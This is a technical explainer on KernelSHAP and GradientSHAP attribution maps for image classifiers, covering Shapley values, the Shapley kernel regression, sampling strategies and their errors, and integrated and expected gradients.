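# KernelSHAP and GradientSHAP for image models, compared with minimal sufficient explanations

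## What is a Shapley value, and what does it say about a prediction?

KernelSHAP and GradientSHAP explain individual predictions of a machine-learning model. For an image classifier, each method produces an attribution map, which assigns every pixel, or every group of neighbouring pixels, a number for its share in the model's output. The number is positive if that part of the image raised the output and negative if it lowered it. These shares are based on the Shapley value, a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. A minimal sufficient explanation, a competing kind of explanation, is a set of pixels that is enough to produce the model's classification.

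### Class scores, coalitions and baselines

An image classifier takes in the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each class, for instance 0.90 for "dog" and 0.04 for "fox". An explanation concerns one of these scores, usually the highest, but a user may also want to know why the score for "fox" is 0.04.

To measure how much a part of an image contributed, we need the score the model would have given without that part. Most image classifiers require a value for every pixel and cannot mark one as absent, so users replace the hidden pixels with other values, called the baseline. The baseline may be black, a mean colour, a blurred copy of the image or a different image. Users also tend to group neighbouring pixels into regions, often called superpixels, and to show or hide each region as a unit.

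The terms "coalition" and "value function" come from game theory. A coalition is the set of regions that stay visible while the baseline covers the rest. The value function v assigns each coalition S a number v(S), the model's score for the explained class when only the regions in S are visible. This is the original picture's score when every region is visible and the baseline's score when none are.

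Take a picture that consists of three regions, A, B and C, and suppose that the model returns these scores:

| Visible regions | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Two ways of measuring how much of the final 0.9 is due to A give different answers. Hiding A in the full picture lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.6, which suggests that A contributes 0.3. Showing A on its own raises the score from 0 to 0.6, which suggests that it contributes 0.6. Using only one of these tests doesn't solve the problem. Hiding each region in turn in the full picture lowers the score by 0.3 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C, which leaves a third of the 0.9 unassigned.

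Hiding one input at a time can miss an input's importance entirely. In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) imagined asking a person who knows Boolean logic for the result of "1 OR 1". If either value is masked, the person still answers 1 with certainty, so this method would wrongly give both values zero importance. Each value is enough to determine the answer, so masking one has an effect only when the other is masked too. Images have a lot of this redundancy, since a dog's head and body may each be enough to identify the dog.

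### The average over orders of arrival

Shapley's rule gets round the difficulty by looking at every coalition a region could join. Start from the bare baseline and reveal the regions one after another, crediting each with the change in score at the moment it appears. The credits depend on the order, so repeat the exercise for every possible order and take the average. Three regions have six orders:

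| Order of arrival | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A, C, B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B, A, C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B, C, A | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| C, A, B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C, B, A | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The averages in the last row are the Shapley values. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described this quantity as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For a picture, the players are its regions.

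The usual formula gives the same result without listing the orders. For a region i out of n regions,

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of regions in S. The second bracket is what i adds to S. The first is a weight, and it counts orders. The regions of S can arrive ahead of i in |S|! different sequences, the regions that come after i can follow in (n − |S| − 1)! sequences, and there are n! orders in all. The weight is therefore the fraction of orders in which i finds exactly the coalition S already in place. For three regions it comes to 1/3 when i arrives first, 1/6 for each of the two coalitions with a single member, and 1/3 when i arrives last. For region A this gives

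φ(A) = 1/3 × (0.6 − 0) + 1/6 × (0.8 − 0.2) + 1/6 × (0.7 − 0.1) + 1/3 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.50

The three values add up to 0.50 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.90, the score of the whole picture.

When A appears, the change is 0.6 if B or C or both are still hidden, and 0.3 if both are already visible. The Shapley value of 0.50 is an average of these effects, and no experiment with this picture will show a change of that size when A appears.

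Štrumbelj and Kononenko proved an equivalent description that explains why A gets less than 0.6. They split the score into contributions from single features (a feature is one input to a model, here a region) and from groups of features, then divided each group's contribution equally among its members. In the example, B and C together score 0.6, which is 0.3 more than the sum of their separate scores, so the pair contributes 0.3. Adding A cancels this extra 0.3, because the full picture scores only 0.9, the sum of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The trio therefore contributes −0.3, and each region gets a third of that. A ends up with 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.50, B with 0.2 + 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.25, and C with 0.1 + 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.15. For "1 OR 1", a person who knows neither value would put the chance of a 1 at 3/4, and the same procedure divides the remaining 1/4 equally, giving each value 1/8.

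Many other rules would also produce a set of shares. The case for this one rests on four properties, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the Shapley values of all regions add up to v(all regions) − v(none). The division covers the whole gap between the score of the picture and the score of the baseline.
- Symmetry: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S that contains neither i nor j, then φ(i) = φ(j). Two regions that always make the same difference get the same share.
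- Null player: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every coalition S, then φ(i) = 0. A region that never changes the score gets nothing.
- Additivity: the Shapley values for v + w are the Shapley values for v plus those for w. If a model adds up the scores of two networks, its attribution map is the sum of their two maps.

Shapley proved that exactly one rule has all of these properties. He listed only three, because his version of efficiency also covered null players, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry.

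### From cooperative games to SHAP

Shapley described the value in a 1951 memorandum for the RAND Corporation and published it in 1953. For decades, mainly economists and political scientists used it. In 2010, Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied it to individual classifications by treating the features as the players and the prediction as the amount to be divided among them. They defined v(S) as the average prediction with the features in S fixed at their actual values and all other features varied over every possible value, minus the average prediction with no features fixed. This averaging removed the need to retrain the classifier for every subset of features, as they had done in earlier work.

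Lundberg and Lee (2016) extended this line of work in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, under the name "expectation Shapley values". In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) called their framework SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations. KernelSHAP and GradientSHAP take their suffix from this name.

Their starting point was that a good many explanation methods have the same form. Each replaces the model, for the one input under study, by a simple sum:

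g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if region i is visible and 0 if the baseline covers it, and φ₀ is the score with no regions visible. Lundberg and Lee identified six existing methods of this form, including LIME, which fits a linear model to the scores of perturbed copies of the input. They then named three properties that the coefficients should satisfy.

Local accuracy, also called efficiency, means that the sum equals the model's actual score when every region is visible. Missingness means that a feature absent from the original input gets a coefficient of zero. All regions are present in an ordinary picture, so this condition has no effect there. Consistency means that if region i adds at least as much to the score under a new model as under an old one, whatever else is visible, its coefficient must not be smaller under the new model. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set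 of coefficients, the Shapley values, has all three properties. They concluded that any method of this form whose coefficients differ from the Shapley values must violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

The mathematics behind consistency comes from Young (1982), *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, which showed that the Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule under which a player's share never falls when the player's contributions rise. Additivity follows from these conditions and doesn't have to be assumed. This strengthens the case for the Shapley value, because additivity is the hardest of the four axioms to defend as fair.

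Young's uniqueness proof did need symmetry, however. Lundberg and Lee describe symmetry as redundant in their setting, but their uniqueness claim needs it too. For example, someone could always reveal the regions in the order A, B, C and keep the credits from that single order, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. These add up to 0.9, so local accuracy holds, and no region's credit can fall when its contributions rise, so consistency holds too. Yet they are not the Shapley values. Symmetry rules this scheme out because the scheme could give more credit to whichever of two interchangeable regions is revealed first. This makes little difference in practice, since Shapley values are symmetric anyway.

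The theorem also guarantees less than its frequent use as an endorsement suggests. Even when all its conditions hold, sums of Shapley values may not match the model's output when only part of the picture is shown. In the example, the values for A, B and C (0.50, 0.25 and 0.15) add up to 0.90, which is the model's output for the whole picture. The values for B and C add up to 0.40, but the model returns 0.6 for those two together.

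### The choice of value function

Lundberg and Lee proved uniqueness "for a given simplified input mapping", that is, after deciding what the model receives when a feature is missing. The theorem determines how to divide the score once the value function v is chosen, but not which v to use. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) compared several value functions from the literature and found that the attributions could differ greatly for the same model and input.

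One of their examples has two inputs, x and y, and a model that returns y² and ignores x. In nearly all of the data, x is 1 and y is 1 or 2 with equal frequency. In one very rare case both are 5, and the task is to explain the model's output of 25 for that case. Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as the average output over cases that agree with the input on the features in S. Knowing that x is 5 identifies the rare case just as surely as knowing that y is 5, so each input gets half of the 22.5-point difference between this output and the overall average of about 2.5. If v(S) is instead defined by a baseline, with x = 1 and y = 1 replacing the missing inputs, changing x has no effect on the output, so y gets the whole difference of 24 points.

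Both pairs of numbers are correctly computed Shapley values. Both satisfy the null-player axiom, because the axiom applies to v rather than to the model, and x does change v under the first definition. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features. The averaging definition gave non-zero values to the seven unused features, while the baseline definition gave them zero. That is a strong reason to prefer a baseline for someone who wants to know what a model computes. The drawback is that someone has to choose the baseline, and for images the choice can change the map considerably.

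### The number of coalitions

Even once v is chosen, Shapley values can rarely be calculated exactly. The calculation requires the score of every coalition, and n regions have 2ⁿ coalitions because each region is either visible or hidden. Three regions require 8 runs of the classifier, ten require 1,024 and twenty require about a million. Fifty regions require more than 10¹⁵ runs, which would take about 36,000 years at a thousand images per second. If each pixel of a 224 × 224 image is a separate player, the number of coalitions has more than 15,000 digits. In *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) put the practical limit at around ten features.

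Štrumbelj and Kononenko dealt with the problem by drawing some of the orders at random and averaging over those. KernelSHAP instead fits a weighted regression to a sample of coalitions, and GradientSHAP averages the gradients of the score, so the maps from both methods are estimates. Even with exact shares, we would not know which pixels are enough for the model to reach the same classification.

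## How does KernelSHAP estimate Shapley values?

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by regression. It runs the classifier on a sample of coalitions and fits a linear formula with one coefficient for each region to the scores. With the right weights on the coalitions, the coefficients are estimates of the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee found these weights by starting from LIME, an older method that fits the same kind of formula.

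### LIME's linear fit

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. For a single picture, it approximates the classifier by the sum g(z) described above, where z records which regions are visible. LIME makes many copies of the picture with different regions hidden and runs the classifier on each. In the version that Lundberg and Lee describe, the average of the neighbouring pixels replaces a hidden region. LIME then chooses the coefficients that minimise

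Σ π(z) × [v(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

Here v(z) is the model's score for the masked copy z. The weight π(z) determines how much that copy counts, and the penalty Ω(g) favours simple formulas, such as those with few non-zero coefficients.

LIME does not specify π or Ω. In Captum, a library of explanation methods for PyTorch models, LIME shows or hides each region with probability 1/2. The default weight of a copy is exp(−d²/2), where d is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the copy and the original. If no pixel value is negative, d lies between 0 and 1, so the weights only range from about 0.6 to 1. The default penalty is a lasso, which grows with the sum of the absolute coefficients and sets small ones to zero.

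With choices like these, the coefficients generally aren't Shapley values, and they may not add up to the model's score. In the three-region picture, the Shapley values are 0.50 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.15 for C. A fit to all eight coalitions with equal weights and no penalty gives 0.525, 0.275 and 0.175, with φ₀ = 0. These add up to 0.975, but the model's score for the whole picture is 0.9.

### The Shapley kernel

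Lundberg and Lee worked out which loss, penalty and weights make the fit satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency. According to their Theorem 2, the loss is the squared error, there is no penalty, and a coalition with k of the n regions visible has the weight

π(k) = (n − 1) / [ (n choose k) × k × (n − k) ]

where (n choose k) is the number of coalitions of that size. This weighting function is the Shapley kernel, which gives KernelSHAP its name.

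The formula divides by zero for k = 0 and k = n, so the empty and full coalitions have infinite weight. In practice, this means that the constant φ₀ must equal the score of the baseline, and φ₀ plus all the other coefficients must equal the score of the whole picture.

For ten regions, the kernel gives these weights:

| Visible regions | 1 or 9 | 2 or 8 | 3 or 7 | 4 or 6 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
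| Coalitions of each size | 10 | 45 | 120 | 210 | 252 |
| Weight of one coalition | 0.1 | 0.0125 | 0.0036 | 0.0018 | 0.0014 |
| Total weight of each size | 1 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

For an image divided into ten regions, KernelSHAP gives a picture that shows only one region, or hides only one, 70 times the weight of a picture that shows half of them. Showing or hiding one region isolates its effect, whereas a picture with half the regions hidden mixes the effects of several.

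Charnes, Golany, Keane and Rousseau had already described the Shapley value as the solution of an equivalent constrained least-squares problem in 1988, in work on econometrics. Lundberg and Lee discovered the parallel while preparing their paper and credited the earlier work in a footnote. Their contribution was to connect the result with LIME and use it to explain predictions.

To see why these weights produce Shapley values, compare two regions, i and j. At the best fit, moving a little credit from j to i can't reduce the total error. Such a move has no effect on the fitted score of a coalition that contains both regions or neither, so only coalitions with exactly one of them matter. These form matching pairs, S ∪ {i} and S ∪ {j}, where S is any coalition without i and j. Both members of a pair have the same size and therefore the same weight. Setting the net effect of the move to zero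 gives

φ(i) − φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) ]

where the first bracket is the Shapley kernel for a coalition of |S| + 1 regions, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. Subtracting the usual Shapley formula for j from the one for i gives the same expression. The regression therefore gets the difference between any two regions right. The constraints also fix the sum of all the values, so each value must be right as well.

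### The regression for three regions

With three regions, each of the six proper coalitions (those that are neither empty nor full) weighs 2/(3 × 1 × 2) = 1/3. Write a, b and c for the coefficients of A, B and C. The bare baseline scores 0, so φ₀ = 0 and a + b + c = 0.9. The fit minimises

1/3 × [ (a − 0.6)² + (b − 0.2)² + (c − 0.1)² + (a + b − 0.8)² + (a + c − 0.7)² + (b + c − 0.6)² ]

Since b + c = 0.9 − a, the last term equals (a − 0.3)². In the same way, the term for A and C becomes (b − 0.2)² and the term for A and B becomes (c − 0.1)². This leaves

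1/3 × [ (a − 0.6)² + (a − 0.3)² + 2(b − 0.2)² + 2(c − 0.1)² ]

If the coefficients didn't have to add up to 0.9, the minimum would be at a = 0.45, b = 0.2 and c = 0.1. The value for A is halfway between 0.6, its score on its own, and 0.3, the drop in score when it alone is hidden. The three coefficients add up to 0.75, which is 0.15 too little. Each coefficient has two squared terms, so splitting the missing 0.15 equally, 0.05 to each, increases the error least. This gives the Shapley values, 0.50, 0.25 and 0.15.

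| Visible regions | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's score | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Fitted score | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Difference | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The fitted scores differ from the model's scores because the regions interact, and a sum of separate contributions can't reproduce those interactions. The coefficients still equal the Shapley values when the regression includes all six coalitions. If some coalitions are missing, the differences for the rest can shift the coefficients away from those values.

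### How Captum and SHAP draw coalitions

On most pictures, software can run only a sample of the coalitions. Captum implements KernelSHAP by reusing its LIME code with different sampling and weights:

1. Run the classifier on the full picture and on the bare baseline. Give both scores a weight of 1,000,000 in place of the infinite weight in the theorem.
2. Draw a number k from 1 to n − 1, with probability proportional to (n − 1)/[k(n − k)].
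3. Give each region a random number and keep the k regions with the largest numbers visible. This makes all coalitions of size k equally likely.
4. Cover the other regions with the baseline, run the classifier and record the score with a weight of 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the number of runs reaches the user's limit.
6. Fit a linear regression without a penalty and copy each region's coefficient to all of its pixels.

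Step 2 omits the factor (n choose k) because step 3 accounts for it by choosing each coalition of size k with probability 1/(n choose k). Each coalition's overall chance of being drawn is therefore proportional to its Shapley kernel weight. With ten regions, about 39% of the draws show or hide exactly one region, and about 7% show exactly five. Every draw counts equally in the fit because the sampling already applies the kernel weights.

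Captum runs the model 25 times by default, including the two runs in step 1. For the three-region picture, 8 runs are enough to calculate the Shapley values exactly, but Captum's 25 usually wouldn't produce the exact values. The code draws each coalition independently, so some of the six proper coalitions come up more often than others, which distorts the fit. By a large-sample approximation, A's estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.04 around the true value of 0.50.

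KernelExplainer, the KernelSHAP implementation in Lundberg's SHAP library, uses a larger sample, with a default of 2n + 2,048 coalitions. Musco and Witter (2024) describe two refinements to its sampling in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*. Whenever it draws a coalition, it also runs the model on the complement, which contains all the other regions. If the sample is large enough to include every coalition of a given size, it runs each of them once instead of drawing at random.

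The default budget covers every coalition when an image has up to 11 regions. KernelExplainer is exact for small n, according to a SHAP notebook that compares it with a brute-force regression over all 2ⁿ coalitions. With 50 regions, the default budget is 2,148 coalitions, which is enough for the 100 that show or hide exactly one region but not for all 2,450 that show or hide exactly two.

KernelSHAP can require many more classifier runs than there are coalitions, because KernelExplainer fills hidden regions with values from a background dataset and averages the resulting scores. If that dataset holds 100 pictures, 2,148 coalitions require 214,800 runs. Using a single baseline picture reduces this to one run per coalition.

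The two libraries also differ in regularisation. Captum's KernelSHAP follows Theorem 2 and applies no penalty. KernelExplainer uses a debiased lasso, in which a penalised fit selects some of the regions and a second fit without the penalty estimates their values. Since version 0.47.0, it has selected ten features by default. On a picture with 50 regions, at least 40 therefore get a value of zero, whatever their Shapley values are. The values must still add up to the full difference in score, so the selected regions' values also include the shares of the others.

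Before that version, KernelSHAP by default used a statistical criterion, the AIC, to choose the number of regions if the sample covered less than 20% of all coalitions, and applied no penalty otherwise. Anyone who wants a value for every region has to change the current default. Because the default changed, two users who both report "KernelSHAP with default settings" may have quite different maps of the same picture, even with the same regions and baseline.

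### The 2017 test of sample efficiency

Lundberg and Lee originally tested KernelSHAP's efficiency on two decision trees. One tree used all 10 of its input features, and the other used only 3 of 100. For one feature of one input to each tree, they calculated 200 separate estimates at each sample size and plotted the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile. KernelSHAP gave more accurate estimates with fewer model runs than the random-order sampling of Štrumbelj and Kononenko. LIME's values could differ substantially from the Shapley values.

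Regression has a clear advantage in this comparison because every run contributes to the estimates for all features, whereas the sampling method estimated each feature separately. But the experiment covered only one feature in each of two small models, and KernelSHAP used a debiased lasso, which is particularly suitable for a tree that uses only 3 of its 100 features.

### Where the sampling error comes from

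KernelSHAP's estimates vary between runs, even though the classifier normally gives the same masked picture the same score. Each run fits a linear formula to a different random sample of coalitions. The formula can't match every coalition's score, so the fit depends on which coalitions are sampled.

Suppose the sample for the three-region picture contains only A alone and B alone. The fit then gives A, B and C the values 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. If the sample instead contains only A with C and B with C, the values are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. C's value is four times as large in the second fit, though the model and the picture are the same. Both sets add up to 0.9 because the fit is constrained to give that total, so a correct total is no evidence that the individual values are accurate.

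If the regions did not interact, the formula would match the model's output for every coalition. KernelSHAP would then calculate the exact Shapley values from any sample varied enough to tell the regions apart. The number of runs it needs therefore depends on both the number of regions and how strongly they interact.

Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, separated the error into bias, which remains after averaging many estimates, and variance, the scatter of the estimates around their average. KernelSHAP is hard to analyse because its regression equations depend on the sample both for how often regions appear together and for the average scores of the coalitions that contain each region. Covert and Lee built an alternative that calculates how often regions appear together exactly, from the known sampling probabilities, and estimates only the average scores. This let them prove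 that their version has no bias.

The original version nevertheless performed much better. In 250 calculations for a prediction of a person's income from census data, its bias was negligible and its variance was far lower than the unbiased version's. Across four tabular datasets, the unbiased version needed between about 24 and 1,270 times as many coalitions for the same accuracy. This is probably because the errors in the two parts of the original's equations partly cancel. The errors cancel completely when regions don't interact.

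Covert and Lee proved that the variance of the unbiased version falls in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of sampled coalitions, and observed the same rate for the original. Halving the standard deviation therefore requires four times as many coalitions.

### Drawing coalitions in pairs

Covert and Lee also proposed running each sampled coalition together with its complement. In the example, if A is sampled alone, B and C are also run together. Because the values must add up to 0.9, these two runs give two measurements of A's value: A adds 0.6 to the baseline and 0.3 to an image that already shows B and C. The fit uses both, so neither extreme dominates the estimate.

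More generally, a pair gives two measurements of the total value of the regions in S. The first, v(S) − v(none), leaves out interactions between S and the remaining regions. The second, v(all) − v(all regions outside S), includes them in full. If regions interact only two at a time, the Shapley rule splits each interaction equally between the two regions, so the average of the two measurements is exactly right. With enough different pairs in the sample, only interactions among three or more regions can cause an error. The example has a three-way interaction, so pairing doesn't remove the error, but it reduces the variance of A's estimate by a factor of about 3.5 for the same number of runs.

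Covert and Lee found similar or larger gains from pairing when they explained 100 predictions from each of four datasets. Without pairing, KernelSHAP needed 12.7 times as many samples on the census data, 7.4 times on bank marketing data, 13.7 times on credit data and 2.5 times on breast cancer data, an average of about 9 times.

Their proof that pairing reduces variance applied to the unbiased version and required a condition on the value function. They had only experimental evidence for the version that people use. *Shapley Values* (2025) later proved that pairing helps KernelSHAP itself and derived the distribution of the paired estimates in large samples. In its numerical example, a sample size of 256 was enough for very accurate estimates on average.

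### Deciding when to stop

KernelSHAP originally gave users no indication of how many coalitions to sample. To address this, Covert and Lee calculate several separate estimates from smaller batches while the full sample accumulates. The spread of these estimates gives the variance at the batch size, which the 1/m rule converts to the variance for the full sample. This provides a confidence interval for every region with almost no extra computation. Users can also apply the rule to forecast how many more runs they will need.

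They suggest stopping when the largest standard deviation is below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest Shapley values. In the example this gap is 0.35, so the largest standard deviation would have to fall below 0.0035. With independent draws, that would take about 2,900 runs, even though the picture has only six proper coalitions. When there are few regions, it is much better to run every coalition once.

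The R package documented in ModelOriented's *Kernel SHAP* combines these ideas. By default, it draws coalitions in pairs until it meets a tolerance of 0.005 or completes 100 rounds. For up to eight features, it evaluates every coalition instead. ModelOriented advises against evaluating every coalition for more than ten features.

### Leverage SHAP

KernelSHAP's use of the Shapley kernel as a sampling distribution is a rule of thumb. The kernel determines how much each coalition counts in the complete regression, but it is not necessarily the best way to choose coalitions when only a few can be run. Musco and Witter used leverage scores, a standard measure of how much a single data point can influence a regression. They proved that, once the constraint on the total is built into the regression, a coalition of k regions has a leverage score of 1/(n choose k).

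This result lets the sampler draw a size k from 1 to n − 1 with equal probability, then draw a random coalition of that size. With 50 regions, about 4% of these draws are coalitions that show only one region or hide only one, compared with about 23% in KernelSHAP. Because the draws no longer follow the Shapley kernel, the regression corrects for the difference by dividing each coalition's kernel weight by its probability of selection. Musco and Witter's method, Leverage SHAP, also pairs each coalition with its complement and avoids drawing the same coalition twice.

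Musco and Witter proved that a number of runs of the order of

n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ)

is enough to bring the weighted squared error of the fit within a factor of 1 + ε of the smallest possible error, with probability at least 1 − δ. The cost therefore grows only slightly faster than the number of regions, whereas an exact calculation takes 2ⁿ runs. "Of the order of" hides a constant factor, however, so the theorem does not give a user a specific number of runs.

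A good fit to the scores can still leave errors in the Shapley values. When the bound on the fit holds, the sum of the squared errors in the values is at most ε × γ times the sum of the squared Shapley values. Here, γ is the error of the best linear fit relative to the part of the fit that reflects differences between regions. In the three-region example, γ is about 0.46. On four datasets with 4 to 12 features, Musco and Witter found median values of γ between 0.14 and 0.40. In a separate test, the errors of Leverage SHAP and both versions of KernelSHAP increased with γ. For a picture in which many regions are each enough for the classification, γ can be large because these regions interact strongly and have similar Shapley values.

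No estimator can guarantee that every Shapley value is accurate to within a fixed percentage using a reasonable number of model runs. Musco and Witter give the example of a value function that is 0 for every coalition except possibly one. Determining whether the Shapley values are zero requires finding that coalition, which may take about 2ⁿ runs.

They compared the estimators on eight tabular datasets, using tree models for which a specialised algorithm can calculate exact Shapley values. The table gives mean errors over 100 calculations for four of the datasets, with ten model runs per feature. The error is the sum of the squared errors in the estimated Shapley values, as a percentage of the sum of the squared exact values.

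| Dataset | KernelSHAP, independent draws | KernelSHAP, paired draws | SHAP library's KernelSHAP | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (10 features) | 5.9% | 0.38% | 0.79% | 0.23% |
| Adult (12 features) | 6.0% | 0.64% | 1.04% | 0.42% |
| NHANES | 5.4% | 0.77% | 0.71% | 0.51% |
| Communities | 11.8% | 2.6% | 2.3% | 1.4% |

These percentages are squared errors, so they make the error look smaller than it is. For the Communities data, 11.8% corresponds to an overall error of about 34% of the size of the Shapley values, and 1.4% to about 12%. For a picture with 50 regions, ten runs per region would mean 500 runs of the classifier.

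Most of the improvement comes from pairing, which reduced the error by a factor of roughly four or more at every sample size in Musco and Witter's tests. Captum uses the sampling method in the first column, which was the least accurate of the four on each of these datasets. Avoiding repeated coalitions made little difference when there were many features, but it reduced Leverage SHAP's error by a factor of up to 10 when there were few.

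Leverage SHAP's error averaged half that of the SHAP library's KernelSHAP over sample sizes from 5 to 160 runs per feature. This average includes some very large gains on small datasets. On the four datasets with the most features, which are closer to a picture with dozens of regions, Leverage SHAP's error was between 49% and 75% of the library's. The advantage shrank or disappeared when Musco and Witter added a lot of random noise to the scores. Such noise can arise when each score is an average over a few randomly chosen baselines.

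The comparison also qualifies the 2017 finding that regression is more efficient than sampling random orders. Permutation SHAP, the SHAP library's current random-order method, had a lower mean error than the library's KernelSHAP on two of the eight datasets, including NHANES, and the two were close on most of the others. Leverage SHAP had a lower mean error than either on seven datasets. It tied with the library's KernelSHAP on the smallest, where both methods could run every coalition.

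The proof of Leverage SHAP's guarantee covers a version in which the number of coalitions of each size is random, while the released code fixes these numbers in advance. Musco and Witter expect the guarantee to carry over to the released code but have not proved it. KernelSHAP now has a guarantee for limited sample sizes too. Musco and Witter credit it to Chen and colleagues, who analysed both methods in a common framework in a NeurIPS 2025 paper.

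The error figures in the table come from tree models on tabular data, where exact values are available for comparison. They don't directly apply to an image classifier, because image regions may interact more strongly than tabular features. With 50 regions, exact values for a neural network are infeasible to compute, so the practical check is to calculate the map several times with different random draws and see how much each region's value changes.

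## How does GradientSHAP work, and does it estimate the same quantity?

GradientSHAP builds an attribution map from a network's gradients, which measure how the score responds to small changes in each pixel. It blends the whole picture with a baseline to varying degrees, rather than hiding parts of it, and averages the gradients computed on these blends. The result estimates the Aumann-Shapley value, which Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed for games with a continuum of tiny players. The Aumann-Shapley value equals the Shapley value for some models but differs widely from it for others.

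### Integrated gradients

The partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which a model's score f changes when input xᵢ changes and all other inputs stay fixed. The gradient lists these rates for all inputs. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 inputs, because each pixel has three colour values. Neural-network software computes all 150,528 rates in one backward pass, whereas KernelSHAP would have to treat each input as a separate player.

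The gradient at the image itself is a poor measure of importance because a network's score often levels off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The score rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x appears unimportant, yet resetting x to a baseline of 0 would remove the entire score.

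Their method, integrated gradients, follows a straight line from the baseline b to the picture x and averages the gradient along the way:

IG(i) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + t(x − b)) dt

The model receives the baseline at t = 0, the picture at t = 1, and an even blend of the two at t = 0.5. If the baseline is black, the blend is the same picture at half brightness. In the example with one input, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, so the average gradient is 1/2. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives x an attribution of 1, the full change in score.

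The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(b). Sundararajan and colleagues call this completeness, and it corresponds to the efficiency axiom for Shapley values. By the chain rule, the score changes along the line at the rate Σ (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ. Integrating this rate from t = 0 to t = 1 gives the total change in score, and the integral of each term is the attribution of one input.

Software replaces the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation model. They advise users to compare the sum of the attributions with f(x) − f(b) and to add points if the two don't match.

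### Averaging over baselines

The factor (xᵢ − bᵢ) means that any input equal to its baseline value gets zero, whatever the model does with it. With a black baseline, for instance, no black pixel can ever appear important. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, addressed this with expected gradients, which replaces the single baseline with random examples from a dataset:

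EG(i) = E[ (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + t(x − b)) ]

Here E is the average over random baselines b and over t, which is uniform between 0 and 1. For each baseline, averaging over t gives the integral above, so expected gradients are integrated gradients averaged over baselines. The attributions sum to f(x) minus the average score of the baselines.

This form requires much less computation. The software can draw one baseline and one point on its line, calculate a gradient there, and repeat, rather than follow a complete line from every baseline. Erion and colleagues wanted to reduce computation because they used attribution maps during training, for example to penalise an image network when neighbouring pixels had very different attributions. Integrated gradients would have required hundreds of extra gradient calculations per training step. With expected gradients, one draw per picture was enough,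 because the errors averaged out over many steps. A map of a single picture needs many more draws because its errors aren't averaged over training steps.

GradientSHAP is the name that software libraries use for expected gradients. Lundberg and Lee's 2017 SHAP paper does not contain the method, although people often cite it as the source, as Captum's code does. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that the paper's framework leaves out integrated gradients. Its uniqueness theorem therefore doesn't establish that GradientSHAP returns Shapley values.

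### The calculation in Captum

Captum based its version, GradientShap, on GradientExplainer in the SHAP library. For each picture, it proceeds as follows:

1. Make several copies of the picture, five by default. Add random noise to each copy if the user has requested it. By default there is no noise.
2. Choose a random baseline for each copy from the set that the user supplies.
3. Choose a random t between 0 and 1 for each copy, and calculate t × copy + (1 − t) × baseline. Every pixel in a copy has the same t.
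4. Calculate the gradient of the class score at each blend.
5. Multiply each partial derivative by the difference between the copy's value and the baseline's value.
6. Average the results over all copies.

GradientSHAP needs one forward and one backward pass per copy, according to Captum's *algorithms comparison matrix*. The number of passes depends on the number of draws, not the number of coalitions, so GradientSHAP can produce a value for every pixel without grouping pixels into regions.

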